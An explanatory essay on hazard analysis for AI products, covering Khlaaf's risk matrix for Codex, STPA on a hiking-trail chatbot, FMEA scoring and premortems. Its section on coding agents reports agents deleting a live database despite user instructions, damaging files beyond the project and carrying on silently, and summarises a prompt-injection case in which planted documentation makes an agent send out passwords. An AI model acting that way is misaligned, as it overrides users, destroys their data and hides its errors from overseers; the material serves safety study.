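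The number and letter together determine what the company has to do:

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Management review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Management review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Management review | Acceptable |
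| E Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | Acceptable |

If a risk is rated "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. Senior managers decide whether to accept an "undesirable" risk. A risk rated "management review" is acceptable once managers have looked at it.

If severity were multiplied by likelihood, enough trivial annoyances could outrank an occasional death, which can't happen in the matrix. But the matrix needs clear categories, and these are loosely defined. Category 1 also includes "direct harm", which a separate table defines broadly enough to cover emotional injury and damage to property. Under a literal reading, an insulting code comment that upset somebody would count as catastrophic. It is also unclear whether "improbable" refers to one suggestion, one user or a year of use by everyone, which makes a large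 difference for a product with millions of users.

Khlaaf and colleagues published ratings for three hazards in a table they describe as a simplified, illustrative sample. They rated the danger that Codex would produce more bugs when given buggy code at 2B, which is unacceptable, and at 2C after safeguards. Biased code got the same two ratings, partly because the harm could fall mainly on one group of people. These ratings don't establish that OpenAI sold a product it considered unacceptable, because the full list of hazards and the managers' decisions aren't public.

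The third rating, for people using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, was 1E because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly described tasks. With safeguards such as a limit on how much code each user could request, the rating became 3E. The change is odd, because such a limit might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly. The change also makes no practical difference, because both ratings call for management review.

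### From a bad suggestion to a safeguard

Suppose a clinic's receptionist who has taken an online Python course builds a booking page with Codex's help. The page stores each patient's reason for visiting, so the receptionist asks Codex to encrypt the entries. Codex suggests a method called ECB, which Chen and colleagues counted as clearly insecure because it encrypts identical pieces of text identically. The page works and the entries look like gibberish, but someone who steals the database and knows why one patient came in can find others who came for the same reason.

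The cause is the bad code in Codex's training data, and the trigger is a request from somebody who can't judge the answer. The effect is that perhaps thousands of patients lose their privacy. Khlaaf and colleagues did not publish a rating for this case, so this one is only illustrative. Many people could suffer serious harm, which suggests category 2. For the likelihood, suppose that Codex's code has a weak setting in 20% of such requests and that beginners notice one in ten of these. Then 18% of the requests end with weak encryption on a real website.

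Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines "occasional" as a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. At 18%, the hazard is above that range and therefore at least "probable", so its rating is 2B and OpenAI would have to act.

Khlaaf and colleagues list several safeguards. The product can highlight generated code and pause between suggestions, so that people take the time to read them. Its documentation can state how much expertise a user needs. A more dependable safeguard is to run each suggestion through a program that recognises insecure code and block what it finds. If this program catches 95% of the weak settings, 0.9% of requests still end badly. The likelihood falls to occasional and the rating to 2C. Senior managers then have to decide whether that is good enough or whether another safeguard is worth adding. The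 team also has to check that the safeguard works, for example by repeating the encryption requests.

The checking program can catch ECB because a simple rule describes it. It would be much less likely to catch a flaw in the receptionist's page that let any patient read another's entry by changing a number in the web address. Chen and colleagues note that such tools are weak at finding flaws that depend on who is supposed to see what. A team that tested its safeguard only on encryption could rate the whole hazard 2C without justification.

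The chance that a receptionist puts a leaky page online is hard to estimate, even with real data on how often AI-generated code has weaknesses. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an early test of Copilot in which about 40% of the generated programs were vulnerable, but the researchers had designed the tasks around high-risk weaknesses. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of public GitHub projects in which 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools had at least one detectable weakness.

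### A model with no conditions of use

The rating also depends on who uses the code and for what. The same ECB suggestion would have done minor harm at most in a student's homework exercise, but Codex could have written identical code for a bank or a hospital. The analysis therefore had to rate a model whose effects depended mostly on decisions other people hadn't yet made.

Safety engineers normally avoid this problem by stating the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For self-driving cars, they call these conditions the operational design domain. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather and dangerous in a city in the snow, so its makers assess it for the motorway and don't let it drive itself elsewhere. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

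Khlaaf argues that without such conditions, assessing the safety of a general-purpose model is intractable, because it has too many uses and each brings its own risks. She also criticizes the 2022 framework, of which she was the first author, because its six sources of hazards are too general to lead anyone systematically to the hazards themselves, and because it isn't clear how to use the framework across many applications.

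Her solution is to assess each intended use separately. For each use, the assessors consider five categories: the area of application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, the groups that discrimination could affect, and the assets at stake. For the clinic, this would bring up the patients, whom the receptionist may have forgotten while getting the page to work, and their health status, which is more sensitive than a list of football results.

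The method is thorough but takes a lot of work. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs before the assessors consider the other three categories. A hospital that adopts a model for one task could manage this, but the model's developer would have to guess which of the thousands of possible uses matter, or forbid most of them. Forbidding most uses would undermine the main selling point of a general-purpose model, which is that customers can use it for anything.

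Separate assessments can also miss the danger of many users relying on the same model. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, point out that one general-purpose model can fail in many high-stakes fields at the same time. If Codex had favoured one flawed encryption setting, a clinic, a bank and a power company might each have judged its own risk tolerable, but an attacker who discovered the flaw could have attacked all three. Only the developer can see this combined risk, so it needs to analyse the model itself as well.

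### Threat modelling or hazard analysis

Khlaaf's paper also argues against using security methods to look for this kind of harm. She defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing people or conditions in those surroundings from harming the system. Threat modelling is a security method for keeping a system's information confidential, correct and available. Codex could still give the receptionist insecure code after a company had completed a threat model of it and fixed every problem identified.

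Khlaaf thinks a threat model can form part of a hazard analysis, because an attack is one way for a dangerous state to arise, but that it can't replace one. Her argument is a little more persuasive because she wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a company that sells threat modelling.

People who use threat modelling for AI harms can reply that they have already widened it beyond attacks. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) advises developers to consider both threats to their system and ways the system could endanger its users, such as a self-driving car failing to recognise a pedestrian. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" doesn't mention attackers. Barrett and colleagues took a scale for rating damage from an American guide to information security and extended it to harms to society. Conversely, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024)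 notes that attacks can cause the harms that safety engineers want to prevent, so safety engineers have to think about attackers too.

The receptionist's booking page is a fair test of both methods. A narrow threat model of Codex starts with what OpenAI has to protect, such as the model, its training data and its customers' requests, and it identifies some real dangers. An attacker could publish malicious code on GitHub in the hope that the next model learns to suggest it, or publish a harmful package under a misspelt version of a popular name. Chen and colleagues found that Codex would complete such a misspelling if the programmer had begun it. Either attack could let a stranger read the patients' entries. But the narrow threat model leaves out the ECB suggestion and the booking form that allows only two genders, because neither involves an attack on Codex.

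A hazard analysis starts with the patients and quickly identifies the weak encryption, the form and the receptionist's misplaced trust. The analysts could miss the harmful package if they think only about accidents. The letter they assign for likelihood is also based on a steady rate of failure, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from thieves who look for weak encryption.

A widened threat model can find all of these, as long as somebody considers beginners as well as attackers, but it is then effectively a hazard analysis. Khlaaf is right that the narrow version is inadequate, but the dispute over the wide version is mostly about terminology. The terminology still has some effect, because a security engineer who hears "threat" will probably think of an attacker first. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), whose title refers to the Chinese word for both safety and security, recommends analysing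 the two together while keeping the concepts distinct. For Codex, this could mean making a single list of losses, then searching separately for causes that involve an attacker and causes that don't.

### Coding agents that run commands

Codex could only suggest code, so someone had to accept and run the code before it could hurt anyone. The coding agents of 2026 edit files, install software and run commands, so they can do damage before anyone has read their code.

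In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user repeatedly told it not to change anything, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled links that make one folder appear inside another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, 42% of which involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

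None of this requires an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents with AI agents of all kinds. In 2025, 13 of them involved no attacker and 50 did. Between January and October 2026, 77 involved no attacker and 59 did. A team that considered only attackers would have missed a minority of the 2025 incidents but more than half of those in 2026. These figures depend on what people report, and people are probably more likely to report dramatic accidents, such as a deleted database. It would still be a mistake to stop looking for attackers, because in the largest group of incidents, attackers hid instructions in text that a coding agent read.

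Copying bad code is still a hazard. Sun and colleagues gave five agents 20 programming tasks in real projects, in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers had picked tasks where a dangerous mistake was possible and similar code was close by, so these numbers don't show how often agents write insecure code in general. Asking agents to review their own code may be a simple safeguard, since they identified the flaw in their vulnerable code about 70% of the time when the researchers asked them to review it.

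Some of the sample ratings are out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues considered it improbable that people would build weapons or aerospace systems with Codex, because it could handle only narrow tasks. An agent that writes a whole application no longer has that limit. If the likelihood rose by one letter, the rating would move from 1E to 1D and the risk would become undesirable. At 1C it would be unacceptable. The framework calls for continuous tests of the model's abilities to catch such changes, but a company also has to redo the ratings.

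The best safeguards are also different. Highlighting the code and pausing between suggestions help little when nobody is reading. What the agent can access matters more. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose working environment contains passwords. An attacker puts a command in a project's documentation, and the agent runs it and sends the passwords out. The attack involves no software flaw. Keeping the passwords out of that environment would prevent this theft and also stop an agent from using them on the wrong database by mistake.

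Permissions also partly solve the problem of undefined conditions of use. OpenAI couldn't know where people would use Codex's code, but whoever runs an agent can decide which folders it may change and which computers it may contact. An assessor can then rate the agent within those limits. The software has to enforce them, though. The Replit user had only given the agent an instruction, which it could ignore. In the 30 incidents examined in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), even experienced developers had trouble telling enforced rules from ones the agent was merely supposed to follow.

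Suppose the clinic's receptionist now asks an agent to remove some test bookings, and the agent deletes every real appointment too. Losing them would be a serious error for many patients, so the severity is again 2. If the agent has full access to the database, an illustrative rating might be 2C. An instruction to be careful could lower the likelihood a little. If the agent can access only a copy of the database, and the receptionist has to approve the deletions before they apply to the original, the rating might fall to 2E, provided the receptionist reads the list before approving it.

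## A hiking-trail assistant analysed step by step

Khlaaf and colleagues searched six areas for ways that Codex could do harm, then rated what they found. STPA, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004, starts instead from losses that the team will not accept. The team then works backwards to the decisions that could cause them, without ever rating how likely the losses are. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They chose an everyday product to show that the method can find problems worth fixing even in software that looks harmless.

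Hong and colleagues modelled the chatbot on an assistant inside ChatGPT for the trail website AllTrails. Its developers wrote a system prompt and connected the language model to a database of trails. When someone asks for a dog-friendly trail near a certain town, the model looks up trails in the database and writes a recommendation. Besides these, the only controls Hong and colleagues knew of were ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

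### Twenty stakeholders and 1,159 hazards

An STPA team begins by listing the stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses the system or is affected by it, and what each values. If hikers value accurate information, for example, inaccurate information is a loss to them. For each loss, the team lists the hazards that could lead to it.

Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to do much of the listing, and told it to include people whom the assistant affects only indirectly. They identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that look after trails. They then listed 145 possible losses for these stakeholders, from which they derived 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model also helped them merge the hazards into 50, while a person decided how broad each one should be.

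The price matters because developers often object that hazard analysis takes too long. But somebody still has to read the results, which takes about 39 hours for 1,159 hazards at two minutes each. The researchers admit the analysis quickly became hard to manage, and they warn against relying too much on the model. Its suggestions may also narrow what people think of for themselves.

One of the 50 hazards was that the assistant recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". The researchers write that they would not have anticipated this hazard without the analysis. A mountain rescuer would probably have identified it quickly, so GPT-4o may have been making up for the lack of such an expert.

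The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends a much shorter list, usually of no more than seven to ten hazards. It also recommends describing each hazard as a state of the whole system and leaving its causes for a later step. By that rule, some of the 50 don't belong on the list. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing source of information, which could contribute to many hazards. Hong and colleagues also trace the loss "lack of personalization" to a system that doesn't support customisation, which is nearly the same complaint.

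They then designed safeguards for three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent to data collection. Users would rate their recommendations and could connect a fitness tracker, and the developers would get a dashboard with automatic alerts. The researchers designed no safeguard for the trail in hazardous conditions, the only one of the four hazards in the paper that is likely to kill anybody.

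The paper is a short argument for using STPA, so the researchers could pick whatever illustrated the method best. But a real team could easily make the same choice, because every user notices poor personalisation and very few will ever reach a flooded river. STPA doesn't require the team to rank its hazards, and the worst one is easy to overlook in a list of 50. The researchers found 10 to 15 possible safeguards per hazard, so a team that worked through the whole list would have 500 to 750 ideas to assess.

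### From a loss to a constraint

Suppose a team analyses the neglected hazard. One morning, a user asks the assistant for a quiet walk with a waterfall that afternoon. The trail that fits best crosses a river at a ford, and it has rained hard for two days. The worst outcome is that the user tries to cross and drowns. A volunteer who goes in after them could drown too, so rescuers are stakeholders even if they have never used the assistant.

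The words "during hazardous conditions" are too vague. Leveson and Thomas advise against words like "unsafe" in hazard descriptions because they don't specify which conditions to prevent. The team could instead write "the assistant leaves a user with a recommendation for a trail that is closed, flooded or under a severe weather warning at the time of the walk".

The phrase "leaves a user with" covers cases where a river rises after the assistant has answered. As with the medical chatbot, the hazard is the advice, not the river or the hiker's decision to cross, because the developers control only the advice.

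The team inverts the hazard to get the first constraint, that the assistant must not leave a user with such a recommendation. If it does so anyway, a second constraint requires that the user find out about the danger before reaching the river.

Neither constraint includes a solution, such as a weather service, because a team that names one this early may overlook better ones. For example, the assistant could describe trails without recommending any for a particular day, and send people to the park's website for current conditions. The team might reject this as too unhelpful, but it should at least consider it.

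### Who controls what

Next, the team draws the control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that makes decisions about something else. It carries out those decisions through control actions and receives feedback about the results. Its decisions depend on its process model, which is its picture of the current situation.

A wrong process model can cause an accident even when nothing is broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded before landing. The computer registered the vibration as a touchdown and turned off the engines in mid-air. This happened to the Mars Polar Lander 40 metres above the surface.

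The trail assistant's control structure might include these controllers:

| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The assistant's instructions, language model and data sources | Reports of dangerous recommendations |
| Assistant | Which trails and warnings the user sees | Date of the walk, user's experience, closures, river levels |
| Park rangers | Whether a trail is open | Conditions on the trail |
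| Hiker | Whether to set out, cross or turn back | Warnings, signs, the sight of the river |

In the diagram, control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards, which makes gaps easier to see. Suppose the trail database contains each trail's length, difficulty and reviews, but no closures. If a ranger closes the ford at nine o'clock, the assistant will still recommend it at ten. A hiker who turns back at the river can write a review, but the developers have no particular reason to read it.

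An arrow in the diagram means only that one controller can send something to another. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the receiver will obey. For example, a ranger can close a trail, but hikers can still climb over the barrier.

### Unsafe control actions

A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and the team checks every control action against all four:

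| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take the action | The assistant gives no warning when the ford is under deep water |
| The controller takes the action | The assistant recommends the ford trail while the river is in flood |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant sends a flood warning after the hiker has lost phone signal |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant stops checking river levels once the hiker has set off, while the water is still rising |

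A full description has five parts. For the recommendation, they are the controller (the assistant), the type of error (it takes the action), the action (recommending the ford trail), the situation (the river is in flood) and a reference to the hazard. The situation is essential because the same recommendation is fine in a dry August. The team has to describe the real situation, not the one recorded in the assistant's data. Any difference between the two belongs in the next step, as a possible cause.

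Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method", and they keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Most hikers would see a flooded river and turn back, but one might arrive at dusk, or follow three friends who have just got across.

Hong and colleagues applied the same check to people's decisions, such as when data scientists choose to change the assistant's language model. The data scientists might switch too early because they trust the new version, or too late because they have more data than they can look through.

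The check also showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the researchers' own dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They therefore proposed a procedure for eliminating false alarms and a monthly meeting with the person responsible for watching the dashboard. This is the most convincing part of their paper, because a software test would have shown that the dashboard worked even if nobody ever looked at it.

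### Why the assistant would recommend a flooded trail

In the last step, the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the flooded ford, the simplest explanation is that the assistant has no information on river levels. It may also get the information too late, for example if the database copies the rangers' closures only once a week. Or it may have the information and misinterpret it. For example, a reviewer may have written yesterday that the water was waist-deep, but the language model summarises 200 reviews, mostly from the summer, as "an easy crossing".

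The rules for choosing a trail can also be at fault. The system prompt might require three suggestions even when only two suitable trails are open. Personalisation can affect safety as well as convenience. Waterfalls are at their best after heavy rain, so the latest reviews of the ford trail may be enthusiastic, and a system that learns from users' ratings could move it up the list just when the river is most dangerous. But a connected fitness tracker might reduce the risk by showing that the user has never walked more than five kilometres.

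Sometimes the controller does the right thing but the action goes wrong afterwards. For example, the assistant might include a clear flood warning, but the user might send a friend a screenshot that shows only the map.

Leveson and Thomas have the team consider how an adversary could cause the same faults. For example, a landowner who wants walkers to stay off one path could post false reviews that praise the ford.

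### From scenarios to safeguards and tests

The scenarios lead to fairly specific requirements. The assistant has to ask for the date of the walk. A separate program should remove every trail that is closed, flooded or under a warning before the list reaches the language model. The model may still suggest the ford trail from its training data, so the program also has to check the finished answer. Where nobody publishes river levels, the assistant has to tell the user that it can't check them.

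The team then repeats the analysis for the new program, because it is also a controller. If the weather service stops responding, the program might treat the missing reply as "no warnings" and approve every trail during a storm. Leveson and Thomas mention this type of error, in which a controller assumes a default value because the feedback never arrived.

The team can now write test conversations in which the best-matching trail is flooded, the user asks for the ford trail by name, or the weather service is down. It should repeat these tests whenever the language model changes. By the rule of three, 300 varied conversations without a failure would put the failure rate in such cases below about 1%.

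The safeguards also have drawbacks. A strict filter might leave nothing to recommend for much of a Scottish winter, and a user who gets no answer may look for a trail on a website with no warnings. STPA doesn't help much with this trade-off because it doesn't estimate how often either problem would occur.

### FMEA and the Risk Priority Number

FMEA does include such an estimate. It also starts at the other end, with the parts of the system. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it in seven steps. The team lists what each part, or each step of a process, has to do. It then lists the ways each one can fail. For every failure, the team identifies the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, identifies the cause and scores how often it occurs, and works out how anyone would notice the failure and scores how difficult that is. Multiplying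 the three scores gives the Risk Priority Number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

In the last step, the team recommends actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers. Rismani and colleagues describe the third score as the likelihood of detection, but multiplying the scores makes sense only if a higher third score means that a failure is harder to notice.

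Suppose the team finds two possible failures in the trail assistant. In one, an outdated database entry hides the flood. In the other, the assistant recommends a trail as dog-friendly although dogs are banned there, and the user drives for an hour for nothing. The team might score them like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated entry hides a flood | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
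| Trail wrongly listed as dog-friendly | 4 | 7 | 5 | 140 |

The dogs come first. If the company acts only on numbers above 100, it will never deal with the flood at all.

This happens partly because the severity scale stops at 10, so a drowned hiker counts for only two and a half times as much as a wasted morning. The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. An RPN of 80 could also come from a trivial annoyance that happens often (2 × 8 × 5). With the same detection score, the flood would outrank the dogs only if its occurrence score doubled to 4, and more people might have drowned by then.

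The team can fix this by ranking failures by severity first, as Microsoft also advises. It deals with every failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity, however small its RPN, and uses the other two scores only to order equally severe failures. The flood then comes before the dogs. It would also come first in the matrix that Khlaaf and colleagues used for Codex, if the team judged the flood at least remotely likely.

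This works only if the severity score reflects the worst effect. An outdated entry usually spoils a hiker's afternoon, so a team that scored the usual effect would give it a 4. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) write in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* that an FMEA team should evaluate each failure by its worst potential consequences.

### When nothing has failed

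FMEA is worse at catching accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe one on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as designed, and an engineer checking its parts for failures could have declared it reliable.

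The same could happen with the trail assistant. The database correctly returns the trail's length and difficulty, the language model summarises them accurately, and the user gets the quiet waterfall walk they asked for. No part was designed to check the river. An FMEA team could find the problem if it listed "recommend a trail that is safe today" as one of the assistant's functions, but it would need to have thought of the danger already to do that.

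The outdated entry is a dangerous failure, so it fits neither category in slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, which assign harmless failures to FMEA and dangers without a failure to STPA. A part-by-part check can also help a team remember dull details, such as the part that converts miles into kilometres.

Some newer methods also look for failures in how people and software interact. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use an invented example in which an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may start ignoring the system or follow its advice without understanding it. They haven't tested whether their method prevents such problems.

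### A ready-made FMEA for machine learning

In 2025 the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland published an FMEA template for machine learning. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues divide the work of building a model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. The template already lists ways each step can fail, possible causes and common countermeasures. A team using the template adds its own scores and assigns someone to each action.

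A model may learn from outdated data if collection takes so long that the season changes. The template suggests limiting when and where people collect the data. This would help anyone training a model on trail reviews, which mostly describe summer.

But the developers of the trail assistant wrote instructions for a model OpenAI had built instead of training their own, so most of the eleven steps took place at another company. The template also keeps the RPN, so a team that uses the template should still sort by severity first. Schmitt and colleagues leave it to future work to demonstrate the benefits with a real example.

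### What 30 practitioners thought

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, then discussed it with them for ten. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a new surgical technique. Participants therefore gave first impressions, without trying the methods on a real project during the study.

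The participants liked the structure of both methods. A few said FMEA resembled exercises they already did. The participants had no trouble naming failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poor postcodes, but doubted they could name them all. They also found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions. Several noticed that FMEA doesn't make anyone think about how people will use the system.

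STPA appealed to participants because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose. Some worried that arrows for control and feedback would oversimplify social relationships. Participants also wondered how to apply either method to a model that has no defined use, the same difficulty Khlaaf later raised about general-purpose models.

Their main doubts were about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, so a long analysis can hurt the career of the person who insists on it. An ethics analyst said that such work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". In some companies, ethics reviews were optional for teams, and the reviewers might have no power to make anyone act on their findings.

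Teams were also short of time and expertise. One research manager said they had a month to build a set of adversarial test data. Teams rarely included people who understood the communities at risk, and it took time to find such people and explain the product to them. A product manager thought companies might have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence that it worked.

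Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. An analysis might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it wouldn't address objections to the guessing itself. A team using STPA can drop the product after concluding that it can't satisfy a constraint, but only if the company is willing to accept that result.

### Three AI systems under STPA

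Two years later, in *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system, from the Netherlands, predicts dangerous infections in premature babies before doctors suspect them. The second, from Canada, learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient and controls the dose without human approval. The third is a group of image generators that artists use to plan videos.

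The researchers found that STPA needed only a few adaptations. They had to extend the losses beyond injury to include performance problems, such as wasted time, and social harms, such as a loss of privacy. For the image generators, they listed no physical harm but included a loss of creativity and diversity. They drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, covering the development of the models as well as their use.

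The diagram for the infection alert showed that the same software can have different consequences when it raises a false alarm, depending on whether doctors must act on it. An accuracy test would have missed this. If doctors are free to ignore the alert, it is feedback, and they are in control. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert partly controls them.

Some of the unsafe actions happened long before anyone used the system. The team preparing the babies' data could include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. The model might then do very well in tests but add little in the ward, where it is meant to detect the infection before the doctor does.

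In all three cases, the researchers found that feedback was missing between the teams responsible for different parts of development. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no regular way to report problems to that group. Each team could test its own work thoroughly without discovering that this feedback was missing.

The study shows that a careful analyst can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but not that another analyst would find the same hazards. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions. The lead author did most of the analysis with advice from specialists, and for the image generators she also ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Few product teams would have time for that. Four graduate students tried out an early draft of the guideline, which helped make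 it clearer but was a very small test. The researchers also warn that a company could use a poor analysis to give people a false sense of safety.

### Does either method find more, or prevent more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time. They add that in some cases, analysts studied a system without being told about an accident it had already had, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a good kind of test because the analysts can't tailor their work to a known answer. But Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves, and their handbook gives no details of these studies, referring readers instead to workshop presentations.

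Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more independent comparison at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method each time. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from one accident and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. The groups received training in each method and then had two hours to list safety requirements.

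On average, STPA produced 44% of the requirements that the groups wrote for a system, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also covered more types of requirement, but it took longer, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in total, but only about 10% more per minute of work. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements with more time.

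These results contradict the claim that STPA is faster, at least for beginners, and give some support to the claim that it finds more. But the three percentages add up to 100 because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared each list with everything the groups wrote and had no independent list of the real dangers. A method could therefore score well by producing many unimportant requirements. There were also only nine lists, one for each combination of method and system.

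None of the three systems used AI. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on an AI product, or tracked products after release to see whether they harmed fewer people when their makers had used either method. Such tracking would make it hard to isolate the method's effect, because companies that choose to do a hazard analysis are probably more careful in other ways too.

Counting requirements also can't show whether anyone acts on them. In an experiment like the one in Stuttgart, Hong and colleagues would have earned a point for finding that their assistant could send someone onto a dangerous trail, though they designed no safeguard against it.

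## Experiments on helping developers foresee harm

STPA and FMEA help a team decide where to look, but someone still has to think of specific cases such as the flooded ford. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) conjecture in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that researchers and developers often miss harms through failures of imagination. They took the phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too simple to match what later happens.

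The researchers had read 35 of the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Some authors counted only benefits to companies, or treated harm as something that happens in wars and mass disasters. Others left the consequences to the engineers who would use their method. One team predicted no negative consequences for society even if its method failed.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also mention programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. Anyone writing an impact statement for the original program would have had to imagine that later use. A checklist might not have helped, because checklists tend to be general and can narrow people's idea of what counts as harm.

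Developers may miss harms because they fail to imagine them, but this remains a conjecture, because an impact statement doesn't show whether its writers failed to think of a harm or thought of it and left it out. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed at work seemed to lack interest at least as much as imagination. Giving developers examples should help if they lack imagination, but uninterested developers will ignore the examples.

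### The premortem

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is one way to prompt people's imagination. Collins sets out the steps in *The premortem*. The leader explains the plan to the team, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

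A premortem asks people to predict failure, which can seem disloyal in an ordinary meeting. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing algorithms for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that would help, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

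Klein's examples are about projects that fail, but an AI product can succeed and still hurt people. If the clinic's team hears only that its message-sorting model "has failed", people may write down late delivery or nurses who don't use it. To find harms, the leader has to describe one. For example, the leader could say that it is next March and a patient who wrote about a numb arm on a Friday evening has died while the message was still in the routine queue. Somebody may then remember that nobody reads that queue at weekends.

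### Where the 30% figure comes from

Collins reports that in a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. People who recommend premortems often say, based on this figure, that premortems improve foresight by 30%, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

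Klein's article describes the result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but the experiment doesn't support the word "correctly". Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found the one that matters or added three bad ones. The experiment also didn't test Klein's team procedure.

Collins describes two later experiments that did test premortems. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students thought, which the experiment could not show.

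Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring foresight. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan, taken from a real project, to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that detonates near the target. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used.

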